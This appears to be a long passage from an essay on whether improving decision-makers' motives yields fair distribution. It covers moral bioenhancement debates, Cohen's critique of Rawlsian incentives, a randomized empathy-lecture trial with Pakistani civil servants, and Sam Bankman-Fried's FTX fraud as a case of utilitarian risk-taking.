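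They tested the objection further with an imaginary computer, the God Machine, which reads everyone's thoughts and changes a person's mind only when that person is about to commit a grave wrong such as murder. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, argued that a person who never considers murder still acts freely, because the machine never intervenes. For people who do consider it, Persson and Savulescu thought the loss of freedom mattered much less than the victim's life. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, agreed that Harris's side still has to explain why the freedom to do wrong should outweigh the value of people doing right.

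Sparrow thought the real threat to freedom was the power of whoever ran the machine. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a slave with a kind master who never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. The same objection applies to Russell's plan. Injected rulers might distribute medicine generously, but patients would still depend on their goodwill and have no way to insist on treatment if the injection wore off.

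A country could reduce the problem of compulsion by making the drug a condition of high office, which nobody has to seek. But someone would still have to decide which motives the drug should strengthen.

### Who decides what counts as moral?

Sparrow argued that any real programme would have to take sides on how much altruism matters compared with, say, a sense of justice. It would then impose the majority's answer on everyone else or, worse, a minority's. Dictators could also use a bogus science of enhancement to present themselves as morally superior.

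Utilitarians have their own reason to worry about moral enhancement. Kudlek points out that parents with more altruism might prefer a small benefit for their own children to a huge benefit for many others. With a stronger sense of justice, people who think it unfair to sacrifice one person for many would become more reluctant to do so, even when the sacrifice would produce more welfare. Like the parents, a health minister with more sympathy might direct it all to patients at home, leaving the foreign patients whom Bentham's Code left out no better off.

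Persson and Savulescu want people to feel more sympathy when there is reason to, not indiscriminately, and they accept that sound judgement is also necessary. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that a drug could bring about only part of the change they want.

### The circle again, and institutions

*Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable* (Andersson, 2014), a blog post by a philosophy student, raised the same circular problem as Russell. Andersson argued that if people are as morally deficient as Persson and Savulescu say, the same deficiencies will affect the institution that runs the enhancement programme. One reader replied that this would count equally against moral education, since flawed adults teach children. The reader added that people may judge well most of the time and still occasionally fail catastrophically, in which case their ordinary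 judgement could be good enough to design a programme.

Another reader described how enhancement might spread without kind administrators. If patients preferred enhanced doctors and banks preferred enhanced staff, ambitious people would take the drug to advance their careers. This would avoid Russell's third premise. But a further comment pointed out that employers may want loyalty and voters may want patriotism, and neither is the same as caring about everyone.

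Sparrow preferred to change institutions. He argued that removing the rewards for selfish and short-sighted behaviour would do more good than any biomedical programme. He thought enhancement would be too dangerous without strong democratic institutions and an educated public that respects people's rights, and that a society with these would probably not need it. Persson and Savulescu doubted that liberal democracy could overcome the defects of human psychology. Sparrow's remedy is also circular, because the people who profit from bad incentives have reason to keep them, as Bentham found.

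Still, institutions have sometimes achieved a great deal with human nature as it is. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization's eradication programme, which ran from 1967 to 1977, had to reach every country, including the poorest and worst governed. It succeeded without anyone using biomedical means to change rulers' motives, though many of the people who worked on it may well have been kind already.

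## Cohen's argument that fair shares need fair-minded people

Institutions might get a technology to everyone who needs it without improving anyone's motives, and the result could still be unjust. G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, made this argument against John Rawls. Rawls thought his difference principle could allow high pay for talented people if it led them to produce more and this benefited the worst off. Cohen replied that the high pay is necessary only because talented people refuse to do the same work for less.

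### The surgeon and the kidnapper

Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, began with a British tax cut. In March 1988 the chancellor, Nigel Lawson, lowered the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Cohen set out one defence of the cut like this:

1. Inequalities are just when they make the worst-off people better off.
2. At a top rate of 40%, talented rich people produce more than at 60%, and the worst off gain as a result.
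3. Therefore the rate should stay at 40%.

Cohen accepted the first premise, with reservations about how people use it, and did not dispute the second, but he asked why the second is true. Suppose a surgeon works five days a week when taxed at 40% and would work four if taxed at 60%. Poor people would do best if the surgeon worked five days and paid 60%, next best with five days at 40%, and worst with four days at 60%. A tax rise therefore hurts the poor only because the surgeon responds by working less.

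He compared this with an argument for paying a ransom: children should be with their parents, and this kidnapper will return the child only for money, so the parents should pay. A family friend can make this argument in good faith, but the kidnapper cannot, because he makes the second premise true and has no justification for doing so.

Cohen thought that high earners, like kidnappers, present their own decision as a fact that everyone else has to accept, though he did not think they were as bad. If the surgeon defends the tax cut to a poor patient, the patient can ask, "Why would you work less at 60%, when you would still be far better off than I am?" The surgeon cannot reply that the poor need the inequality, because the surgeon's own choice creates that need.

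An argument for a policy passes what Cohen called the interpersonal test if any member of society could use it to justify the policy to any other member. An argument that fails may still give people a reason to accept the policy, but it treats some of them as outsiders. British governments in the 1960s treated Swiss bankers this way, as a force to placate, and nobody expected the bankers to justify themselves to British voters.

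### When extra pay passes the test

The objection does not apply to several kinds of extra pay. If the surgeon's fifth day is so exhausting that working it at 60% would make life miserable, higher pay compensates for that burden and makes people's overall positions more equal. Cohen also set aside people who would work just as hard after a tax rise, because their threat to work less is a bluff.

The surgeon could also claim to deserve the money, or to own their labour and be free to sell it at any price. Cohen rejected these claims but did not try to refute them in the lecture. Rawls could not use them, because he thought people owe their talents largely to luck.

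A harder reply is that some people cannot work as well without the prospect of a large reward. Cohen thought this was mostly a matter of habit and expectation. At a seminar after the lectures, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler pointed out that a runner may need competition to reach their fastest time, and that money might work the same way. Cohen accepted the criticism and conceded that he had not shown that a large society of committed egalitarians could last. If it could not, he granted, equality might remain a value without being a sensible policy goal.

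### Two readings of Rawls

The dispute is about what "necessary" means. On what Cohen called the lax reading of the difference principle, an inequality is necessary if the worst off would lose without it, given how selfishly people actually behave. On the strict reading, it is necessary only if they would lose without it no matter what people were willing to do.

Cohen argued that Rawls had committed himself to the strict reading. Rawls described a just society as one whose citizens act on its principles in their daily lives, and he compared the difference principle to the attitude of a family whose members do not want to gain unless the others gain too. Cohen tested the comparison with an example of two brothers in New York, where the better-off brother has a benefit level of 6 and the other has 5. In Chicago they would have 10 and 6, and in Boston 8 and 7. The better-off brother could propose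 Chicago and truthfully say that both would gain, but if he put the worse-off brother first, he would choose Boston.

Suppose a doctor could get £40,000 a year for a hospital post, but £15,000 would cover everything the job requires and compensate for its burdens. Cohen thought a doctor who sincerely accepted the difference principle would take £15,000 and leave £25,000 for other people. No government could secure this by law alone. It would take an egalitarian ethos, a shared habit of not pressing every advantage in the market. People with this habit would not have to think about the poor whenever they took a job, just as most honest people do not consider stealing whenever they enter a shop.

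### Is the seller asking for a ransom?

The seller who could charge 20 but insists on 60 seems to be in the doctor's position. Paying the seller 1,601 brings the price down and leaves the buyers better off, but they need to pay it only because the seller would otherwise charge 60.

Part of the payment may be legitimate, though. If the firm spent 700 inventing the product, it needs 700 to break even at a price of 20, and the other 901 is what it charges for not using its market power. If half of all such projects fail, each success has to bring in 1,400, and the excess falls to 201. So whether the payment is mostly compensation or mostly ransom depends on costs and risks that the seller knows best and has a reason to exaggerate.

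The comparison with kidnapping also fits a seller less well, because the kidnapper takes a child the parents already had, while buyers would never have had the product without the inventor. And Cohen confined his argument to people who exercise talent, leaving aside returns on invested capital. If a firm replied that its patent entitles it to charge what it likes, it would still be relying on the incentives argument, because governments usually defend patents as a way to encourage invention.

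The buyers can still decide to pay. *Justice for we but not for me* (2009), a blog essay on Cohen's work, points out that even a general policy of paying ransoms can be prudent when the payments are not just. Cohen thought that buyers in this position could reasonably accept or refuse. Strikers sometimes hold out for longer than the extra wages are worth because they do not want to cooperate with something unfair.

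### Does justice apply to personal choices?

Rawls meant his principles to apply to what he called the basic structure of society, which includes its constitution, property law, markets and taxes. On this view, a doctor who obeys just laws and pays her taxes may bargain for the highest salary she can get.

In a later essay, *Where the Action Is* (1997), Cohen asked why justice should apply only to the basic structure. Rawls focused on the basic structure because it profoundly affects people's lives, but customs do too. A country's laws may treat husbands and wives equally while custom leaves wives with nearly all the housework. If the basic structure excludes such customs, Rawls's reason for focusing on it does not support the exclusion. If it includes them, justice must also apply to personal choices, because a custom consists of what people choose to do.

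This is a strong reply to the claim that personal choices are outside the scope of justice. The philosopher Andrew Williams gave a better reason for excluding them. He argued that rules of justice have to be public, so that people can tell what the rules require and whether others are following them. People can look up a tax rate, but they can't see how much a doctor dislikes the work, so they can't tell whether £25,000 is fair compensation or greed.

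Cohen answered in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), which includes a version of the 1991 lecture. He pointed out that British people expected one another to "do their bit" during the Second World War, although nobody could say exactly how much each person owed. *Gender, Social Justice and Publicity* adds that an egalitarian ethos could take forms that people can check, but counts this as only a partial victory for Cohen. Companies may be easier to check than doctors. If a drug company had to publish its research costs, as Bentham's prison contractor had to publish his accounts, outsiders could judge how far its prices exceeded those costs.

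Checking matters even more if duties depend on what other people do. *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives* (2019) argues that some duties of justice bind people only if others do their part, and that whether it is wrong to accept a market wage depends on how others behave. A seller who charges 20 while every other firm charges as much as it can might fairly object to carrying the burden alone. Cohen partly allowed for this. He was describing a society in which talented people in general accept modest pay, and he did not expect each of them to be a "unique moral hero".

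### Room for one's own life

Scheffler had argued that morality lets people give their own interests some extra weight, a permission he called an agent-centred prerogative. Cohen accepted this but doubted that it could justify the gap between rich and poor in Britain. In the pricing example, if the seller may count its own dollar as worth two of the buyers', the fair price is 46.7, which is well above 20 but does not justify charging 60.

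The philosopher David Estlund replied that once Cohen allows this permission, he can hardly refuse others. A doctor might want the extra £25,000 to look after a sick relative, which is neither selfish nor unjust. A society of conscientious people could then still need unequal pay to staff its hospitals. This seems right, so an egalitarian ethos might reduce inequality much less than Cohen hoped. *If You're an Egalitarian … So What?* (Pleasants, 2023) addresses the related question of what Cohen's view requires of rich egalitarians in today's societies.

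Critics also objected that Cohen's view threatens people's freedom to choose their work, which Lang calls the freedom objection in *Rawlsian Incentives and the Freedom Objection*. Cohen's example in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* is a woman who would rather be a gardener on £20,000 than a doctor on the same pay, but who would be a doctor for £50,000. Society could force her into medicine, pay her more than others or lose a doctor. Cohen pointed to a fourth possibility, that she freely chooses medicine at £20,000 because patients need her. This answers the charge of coercion, since nobody forces her. But if the patients' need doesn't move her, a society that won't force her still has to give up either equality or a doctor.

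### A nation of devils

Two centuries earlier, the German philosopher Immanuel Kant had argued in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that good government does not depend on good people. He wrote that even a race of devils could organise a state, "as long as they can think". Each devil wants laws that protect him and secretly hopes to exempt himself from them. A well-designed constitution sets these private intentions against one another, so that the devils behave in public as if they did not have them.

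Kant described a state at peace under law, which every devil has a selfish reason to want. Cohen was concerned with how people share what they produce, where interests conflict more sharply. Intelligent devils would agree to pay the seller 1,601 because both sides gain, but a devil who owned the firm would never agree to charge 20 without getting something in return.

However, the other devils could outvote the owner and cap the price at 21. The firm could still make 79 by selling 79 units, which is better than closing, and buyers would gain about 3,120 without paying a lump sum. For a product that already exists, a law can therefore achieve nearly everything the seller's benevolence would. But a firm that expects the cap will not spend 700 on the next invention. Similarly, the surgeon can respond to a tax by working less, and the state cannot prevent this without forced labour. Cohen's argument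 is therefore strongest where talented people can still withhold something, such as future work or inventions.

Kant also thought that a good constitution produces good morals, and that people should not expect good morals to produce a good constitution. Cohen could accept the first claim. He quoted John Stuart Mill's view that selfishness is so deeply rooted only because existing institutions encourage it. If Kant and Mill are right, institutional design might eventually create the ethos that Cohen wanted.

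### What a utilitarian would do

For a utilitarian, paying is right if no available alternative does more good, whether or not the seller could justify the payment to the buyers' faces. That depends mainly on what the payment encourages. Paying kidnappers leads to more kidnapping, while paying inventors may lead to more inventions. This difference matters more to a utilitarian than the similarity Cohen found between kidnappers and inventors.

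Still, a utilitarian has reason to prefer a population that does not need to be paid, at least where buyers are poorer than the firm's owners, because the buyers would then keep the 1,601. But a utilitarian would also count the downsides of creating such a population, including any loss of effort if Cohen was wrong about what motivates people.

Mill, a utilitarian, came close to holding both views. In *Principles of Political Economy* he called it an injustice to pay people more for natural ability, because it means "giving to those who have". He also said such pay would remain "highly expedient" until education had changed people's characters.

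### Justice and policy

Cohen drew the same distinction. He called the lax difference principle a way of limiting damage, and thought it would be reckless to abolish incentives while talented people insisted on them. In the 1920s the Bolshevik leader Nikolai Bukharin told Russia's richer peasants to enrich themselves, and Cohen said he would have given them the same advice without calling it just. Johannsen's *Cohen on Rawls* describes Cohen's later version of the distinction, which separates ultimate principles of justice from the "regulatory rules" that guide action. A government needs regulatory rules, and they have to take account of how people will respond.

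Cohen's argument partly supports the necessity claim for anyone who accepts the difference principle. People who can withhold their talents will usually end up with more than the strict principle allows unless they choose to take less, so a fully just distribution depends on their motives. But for a government choosing between a lump sum, a price cap and an appeal to conscience, the argument shows only that the lump sum may be unjust, and an unjust option could still be the best one available. Cohen also left open how to create an egalitarian ethos on purpose. He thought reformed education could change people's habits over time, but he offered no evidence that it would.

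## Teaching altruism to officials: the Pakistan trial and related evidence

A trial in Pakistan offers some of the evidence that Cohen lacked on whether education can change how people treat others. In *Altruism in Governance*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024) describe giving short lectures on empathy to people entering the country's senior civil service. They assigned the lectures at random, which matters because people who choose to attend a course on empathy may already be kinder than those who don't.

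### The officials and the lectures

The trial covered all 213 people who entered the service in one year. They were trainee civil servants, mostly in their twenties, though Mehmood and colleagues call them "junior deputy ministers". They would go on to work in district administration, policing, tax collection and diplomacy. *Training Effective Altruism* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2022), an earlier account of the same trial, reports that about 14,500 people had sat the entrance examination. The job comes with a house, a car and a chauffeur. When the researchers surveyed an earlier intake, 70% said they had joined for the perks and power rather than to serve the public. A reformer of values would want to reach people like these, although they did not yet control much.

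The training academy's rules forbid random assignment in on-site training, but in 2020 the pandemic kept the trainees at home, where the rules did not apply. That October the academy's director emailed each trainee a link to one of four recorded lectures and warned them not to share it.

Fifty-three officials watched the usefulness lecture, which lasted about 18 minutes. The lecturer asked why profit-seeking companies such as Google spend money teaching their staff empathy, and answered that it pays. She described an admired Pakistani official known for helping his juniors, and cited studies in which considerate managers had happier staff and higher sales. She concluded that empathy was "not just the right thing to do" but also the most sensible thing for an official's own performance.

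Another 54 officials watched a 13-minute lecture on malleability, the idea that people can become more or less empathetic. Its examples included early Muslim leaders who had fought Islam before they championed it. Another 53 watched a lecture of about 18 minutes that covered both ideas. As a control, the remaining 53 watched a lecture on gross domestic product and inflation.

Everyone wrote a short essay on their lecture. Two weeks later they joined a two-hour video call, where they discussed the lecture, heard a talk on emotional intelligence and played 12 games. In the dictator game, one player divides money with a stranger who has no say. A charity version let players give up money to buy measles vaccines through UNICEF.

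The researchers also tracked the officials' behavior outside the games. About two months after the lectures, volunteers from a blood bank in Lahore phoned the officials to ask for donations. They told half that the bank urgently needed their blood type, and the other half only that it urgently needed blood. Later the academy let the officials choose between visiting an orphanage and hearing a lecture by a senior official, and then between another such lecture and a week of teaching in a poor school. Six months after the trial began, academy examiners graded them on teamwork and other skills.

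### What changed

Only the officials who saw the usefulness lecture behaved clearly differently from those who heard about macroeconomics. The table gives Mehmood and colleagues' main estimates. Game scores run from 0 to 100, and effects on grades are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's results vary.

| Outcome | Macroeconomics group | Effect of usefulness lecture |
|---|---|---|
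| Dictator game | 50 | +6 |
| Giving to UNICEF | 60 | +20 |
| Cooperation game | 54 | +14 |
| Agreed to give blood | about 20% | +21 points |
| Made an appointment to give blood | about 16% | +26 points |
| Volunteered in a poor school | 36% | +24 points |
| Teamwork grade | – | +0.48 standard deviations |
| Research methods grade | – | no clear effect |

The group was also about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the orphanage visit, according to the paper's text. In a game that rewarded players for reporting high die rolls, their average report was close to 3.5, the average expected from honest players. The macroeconomics group reported higher numbers.

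The usefulness lecture made no detectable difference when volunteers asked officials for blood in general, but it raised agreement by about 50 points when they asked for the official's own type. Mehmood and colleagues infer that the lecture made officials think about whether a donation would actually help someone, which is close to how a utilitarian would decide. However, the blood bank was short of every type, so the general requests were just as urgent, and a well-informed utilitarian would have agreed to those too. The officials may have found a more specific request harder to refuse, although the macroeconomics group did not respond to it similarly.

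Only about 26 people from each lecture group received each type of request. The lecture's effect on appointments was 12 points after a general request and 42 after a specific one, but with so few people, that gap could be due to chance. The researchers recorded what people promised on the phone, not how much blood they gave.

### Doing good to think well of oneself

To explain why only one lecture worked, Mehmood and colleagues use a model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. In this model people do good partly because they want to see themselves, or want others to see them, as good. A person chooses an amount of good, a, to maximise

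(v + by)a − ka²/2 + μE(v | a, y).

Here v is how much the person cares about doing good for its own sake, y is the outside reward for each unit of good, such as a better career, and b is how much the person values that reward. The burden of doing good is ka²/2, and each further good deed adds more to it than the last. In the final term, E(v | a, y) is how caring the person appears, given what they did and what they stood to gain, and μ is how much they want to appear caring.

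An outside reward therefore works in two directions. It makes good deeds pay, but it also makes them weaker evidence of a good heart, because a selfish person would do them too. Someone who gives blood for £50 looks less generous than someone who gives it for nothing. This is one explanation for crowding out. If people's concern for others and their interest in rewards both follow bell curves and are unrelated, the person's best choice is

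a = (v + by)/k + μ/(1 + θ²y²),

where θ is how much people vary in their interest in rewards, divided by how much they vary in their concern for others. When θ is high, a rewarded good deed reveals little about the person's character.

Mehmood and colleagues treat the usefulness lecture as an increase in y, since officials learn that empathy helps their careers. They treat the malleability lecture as an increase in θ, because a good deed today is weaker evidence of what someone is like if character can change.

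Suppose that v, b and k are all 1, and that officials at first see no reward for empathy, so y is 0. Let the usefulness lecture raise y to 1 and the malleability lecture raise θ from 0.5 to 1. The amount of good that officials do then depends on how much they care about their image:

| Concern for image (μ) | Macroeconomics | Usefulness | Malleability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 | 2.5 |
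| 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | 6.8 | 7 | 5 |

When μ is 2, the model reproduces the trial's pattern, in which only the usefulness lecture worked. When μ is 1, it predicts that the combined lecture would have more than half the effect of the usefulness lecture. When μ is 6, it predicts that the usefulness lecture would make officials slightly less generous. The trial did not measure μ or θ, so the model shows that the results are possible but does not explain why they had to turn out this way. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that its predictions are ambiguous. In their 2022 account, they instead attributed the combined lecture's failure to a fall in μ.

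Their one piece of direct evidence comes from asking officials to rate the importance of various traits from 1 to 4. They say that the malleability lecture lowered the ratings for prosocial traits, but its estimated effect on the rating for altruism was a drop of only 0.05, with a margin of error about five times as large. The only clear changes were in the rating for competition, which fell by 0.56 after the usefulness lecture and by 0.94 after the combined one. The combined lecture apparently changed what officials thought, although it did not change how they behaved.

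### Was the lecture utilitarian?

The researchers call the usefulness lecture "utilitarian", and in 2022 they presented it as training in effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence to do as much good as they can. They linked it to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that distance does not reduce our duty to help people in need. The lecturer did not make this argument or ask officials to count everyone's welfare equally. She reminded them that many poor citizens depended on their decisions, but most of her evidence was about happier subordinates, better sales and successful careers. The researchers dropped effective altruism from the title of their 2024 paper but still called the lecture "utilitarian".

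Like Bentham's plan for officials, the lecture appealed to self-interest, but it changed what officials believed about their rewards rather than the rewards themselves. If that is how it worked, the effect might not last, because an official who later saw ruthless colleagues win promotion would have a reason to stop believing the lecturer.

Career motives alone could explain some of the results. The academy ran the field trips and recorded who went where, so a trainee who had just learned that successful officials are known for their empathy might well choose the orphanage over the lecture hall to make a good impression. Mehmood and colleagues doubt that officials were acting to please the researchers, because the malleability lecture also praised empathy yet changed nothing, and because the academy collected the field trip data and the grades separately. Officials may still have wanted to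 please the academy, though, since the malleability lecture did not promise anyone a better career. The blood bank calls are harder to explain through ambition, because agreeing only when the caller named the right blood type had no obvious career benefit.

The officials also played a game designed to measure their taste for redistribution. Those who saw the usefulness lecture scored 1 point out of 100 higher than the macroeconomics group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mehmood and colleagues take this as a sign that the lecture increased altruism rather than a preference for equality. The result is less encouraging for someone who wants officials to spread a technology's benefits more evenly, because a person can give more to a stranger or a charity without becoming more willing to redistribute.

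### How far to trust the numbers

The combined lecture had almost no effect on giving, which is a warning sign. It was as long as the usefulness lecture, repeated much of it word for word and ended with the same advice that empathy is good for you. Yet the difference between the two lectures' effects is too large to attribute easily to chance. Either a few minutes on malleability cancelled the benefit, which is possible under the model, or the usefulness group's results were partly luck.

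With groups this small, the results may be due to luck. A trial with 53 people in each group can reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more, which is large for a short video and some follow-up work. Mehmood and colleagues compare their effects to those of a year of mentoring for German schoolchildren. Statistically significant estimates from small trials also tend to be exaggerated. The researchers calculate that if the true effects on giving in the two dictator games were half of what they estimated, significant results from a trial like this one would overstate them roughly twofold on average.

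Mehmood and colleagues also tested many outcomes. Twelve games and three empathy lectures make 36 comparisons, and about two would look significant at the usual 5% level even if no lecture had any effect. Under their strictest correction, none of the game results is significant, nor is the result for blood appointments, and the lowest corrected p-value is 0.144. A more lenient correction gives p-values of 0.06 for the dictator game, the cooperation game and the appointments. The strict correction may be too harsh because the outcomes are related, but it does not support the paper's conclusion that the results are robust to multiple testing.

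Two accounts of the same trial also differ on whether players received real rewards. According to the 2024 paper, the games were "non-incentivized", which suggests that players gave away money they would never have received. Mehmood and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they had rewarded players with vouchers worth $100 to $150 at a luxury department store. The difference matters because players sacrifice nothing when they give away imaginary money.

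The orphanage result has a similar problem. The increase is about 20 points in the text of the 2024 paper and 22 in the 2022 table, but 49 in the 2024 table. Chance is very unlikely to explain an increase of 49 points, but the evidence for an increase of 22 would be much weaker. Several statistical tests in the 2024 table are also identical to those from 2022, although the estimates they are supposed to compare have changed. This looks like a mistake in updating the table, and it makes the field results harder to rely on until someone reanalyses the data. Mehmood and colleagues describe the trial as an early finding that other researchers need to replicate.

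### The policy results that disappeared

The most important claim for this subject came in 2021, when NES, the Moscow university where Mehmood works, announced that a year after the lectures the trained officials were twice as likely to choose social policies and recommended over four times as much extra funding for them.

The December 2022 paper reports that officials could write to the finance ministry to recommend money for renovating orphanages and schools. In the macroeconomics group, 4% wrote about orphanages and 16% about schools. The usefulness lecture raised these shares by 31 and 39 percentage points. It also raised the average recommendation for orphanages from about 18,000 Pakistani rupees to 91,000 (roughly $110 to $540 at the time). These averages include officials who recommended nothing, but the sums are still small for building work.

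Nearly all of this effect came from officials who had also received a popular book on empathy and written essays about it. Those who saw the usefulness lecture without getting the book were no more likely to write to the ministry than the comparison group. A lecture might therefore need reinforcement before it changes how officials do their jobs. This pattern also means that the finding rests on even smaller groups.

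The 2024 paper omits the letters without explanation. They are also missing from Mehmood and colleagues' abstract in the *Journal of Development Economics* and from the abstract of a July 2022 version. The researchers may have had a harmless reason, such as a request from the government or a referee who wanted a shorter paper. But without the letters, the published evidence covers only games, promises to donate blood, field trips and grades. None of these involves an official deciding who gets a public service, so the trial does not establish that teaching empathy makes such decisions fairer.

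### Can an argument make people give more?

Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) tested something much closer to utilitarian teaching in an online experiment, reported in *Comparing the Effect of Rational and Emotional Appeals on Donation Behavior*. They gave some participants a version of Singer's best-known argument. Most people think they should save a child who is drowning in a shallow pond, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer concludes that they should also give up small luxuries to save children far away. The researchers added that evolution may explain why people feel more for those nearby, and that this is no reason to think distant people matter less.

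Other participants saw a picture of a single child in need, an emotional appeal that charities often use. Another group received both the argument and the picture, and a comparison group received neither. The argument and the picture each increased donations. Their effects did not differ significantly, and combining them did not work significantly better than using one alone.

So an ethical argument can change behaviour without any promise of personal gain. But the participants were members of the public deciding on a single donation soon after reading the argument. A drug company executive who accepted Singer's argument would have to act on it for years against shareholders' wishes, and might lose their job for it.

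### What managers learn at business school

Evidence about people with real power comes from longer, more demanding courses, such as business degrees. *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2022) studied what happens to workers when a manager with a business degree takes over a firm. Within five years, wages were 6% lower in the United States and 3% lower in Denmark than they would otherwise have been. Workers' share of the firm's income fell by 5 percentage points in the United States and 3 in Denmark.

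In a firm with 100 workers on $50,000 each, a 6% pay cut moves $300,000 a year from workers to owners if nothing else changes. Sales, investment and employment grew no faster under business-educated managers than at other firms, so growth did not justify the cut. When foreign demand for a firm's exports increased, managers without business degrees shared the extra profit with their workers, while those with business degrees did not.

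These managers were not assigned at random, so a firm that already planned to cut wages might have hired a business graduate to do it. Acemoglu and colleagues found no sign that wages had been falling faster before the appointment, and they found similar effects when the change of manager followed a retirement or death. Less generous people may also be more likely to study business. To test this, the researchers used Danish students whose role models had influenced them to take a business degree, and the results again suggested that the education itself was responsible.

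If this is right, education can change how powerful people divide income. In the terms of the earlier pricing example, the managers' education lowered the weight they put on other people's gains. That supports the idea that values affect distribution, but it also shows that changing values can make distribution less equal.

### Economics for judges

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2022) examined a two-week economics course for American federal judges. The legal scholar Henry Manne started the course in 1976, and nearly half of all federal judges eventually attended. The study used published appeal court opinions and about one million criminal sentences to compare judges' decisions before and after the course with those of judges who had not attended.

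After the course, judges used more economic language, reached more conservative decisions in economic cases and ruled against regulatory agencies more often. They also gave harsher criminal sentences. Judges chose whether to attend, so some may have been moving in this direction anyway. Ash and colleagues adjusted for many characteristics that predicted when a judge would attend, and the results held.

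The course may not have changed what judges valued. A judge who learns that longer sentences deter crime might impose them out of the same concern for the public as before, and one who comes to believe that a regulation does more harm than good can strike it down without caring less about the people it was meant to protect. VoxDev's *Training policymakers in econometrics* describes a related effect in Pakistan, where deputy ministers who learned statistical methods wanted more evidence about cause and effect and responded to it more. Correcting decision-makers' mistaken beliefs may be easier than changing their motives, and it may sometimes be enough to make distribution fairer.

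Whoever chooses the curriculum influences the decisions its students later make. Federal judges decide cases about companies, workers and regulators, and corporations helped fund Manne's programme. Russell worried that the people administering his injection would have their own purposes, and a course that changes how judges rule gives its sponsors a similar opportunity to serve theirs.

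## Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX: a utilitarian with few checks

The Pakistan trial was meant to make officials somewhat more generous. Sam Bankman-Fried, the American founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, already professed a full utilitarian concern for everyone's welfare, and he controlled billions of dollars. His career is therefore a useful test of the sufficiency claim, which holds that fair distribution follows once decision-makers care about everyone.

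### Earning in order to give

Bankman-Fried's parents were law professors at Stanford, and his mother was a well-known consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their results. While Bankman-Fried was a student, William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, encouraged him to "earn to give", or take a highly paid job to donate the money. He became a trader, founded the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and started FTX in 2019. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, introduced him as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects.

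In January 2022, the economist Cowen (2022) called Bankman-Fried "a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian" in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, and Bankman-Fried agreed. He said he was most excited about preparing for pandemics and wanted to pay for vaccine stockpiles and distribution networks.

### How he ran the two companies

Customers sent FTX money and cryptocurrency to trade with, and Bankman-Fried assured them that their assets were safe. In *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, Judge Parker (2026) drew on the trial evidence to describe what Bankman-Fried did with those assets. Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX and Alameda, which was FTX's largest customer and its main market maker, meaning it stood ready to buy and sell so that others could always trade. FTX's co-founder, Gary Wang, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had written special privileges for Alameda into the exchange's code.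 These gave Alameda a $65 billion line of credit. Some customers' deposits also went straight into Alameda's bank account.

Few people were in a position to object. FTX had no risk management team and no chief risk officer. Bankman-Fried told the jury that this was by far his biggest mistake. John Ray, the insolvency specialist who replaced him, told the bankruptcy court that many FTX companies had never held a board meeting.

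Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by more than $40 billion in late 2021 but by only about $10 billion in June 2022, and its lenders began to recall their loans. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda by then, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay the lenders with FTX customers' money and to send one of them a false balance sheet. He also spent customers' money on property, political donations and investments. On 2 November 2022 a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

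### Conviction, appeal and repayment

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. The following March, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). The news site Unchained reports that Kaplan also found that Bankman-Fried had lied in court, including about when he learned that Alameda was spending customers' deposits.

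On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that the jury should have heard more evidence that his investments would eventually cover what he owed. Parker and two other judges rejected this argument in June 2026, because a person who obtains money by a serious lie commits fraud even if he means to pay it back. In September he asked the US Supreme Court to review the conviction and the forfeiture (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*). He has also applied to President Trump for a pardon (The Straits Times, *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon*, 2026). Both requests appear to be undecided as of early December 2026.

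In October 2024 a bankruptcy court approved a plan to pay about 98% of FTX's creditors roughly 119% of their claims, valued at November 2022 prices. A customer who had held one bitcoin was therefore due about $20,000, when buying another would have cost more than $60,000. The journalist White notes that some of FTX's investments, especially its stake in the AI company Anthropic, became lucrative after the collapse and helped to fund the repayments. The recovery was partly luck, and it does not show that the risk was worth taking when Bankman-Fried took it, or that customers had agreed to bear it.

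### Double or nothing

Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare. A risk-neutral person cares only about a gamble's expected value, the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. Bankman-Fried said he felt "very strongly" that the answer was yes. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of everything disappearing, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing.

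Bankman-Fried had two caveats. The two Earths must not interact, since people from the first might have settled the second anyway, and a real player could hardly know that the odds were as described. Setting these caveats aside, he defended continuing to play. When Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

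If the world is worth 1 at the start, one round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02. After n rounds the expected value is 1.02ⁿ, and the chance that anything is left is 0.51ⁿ.

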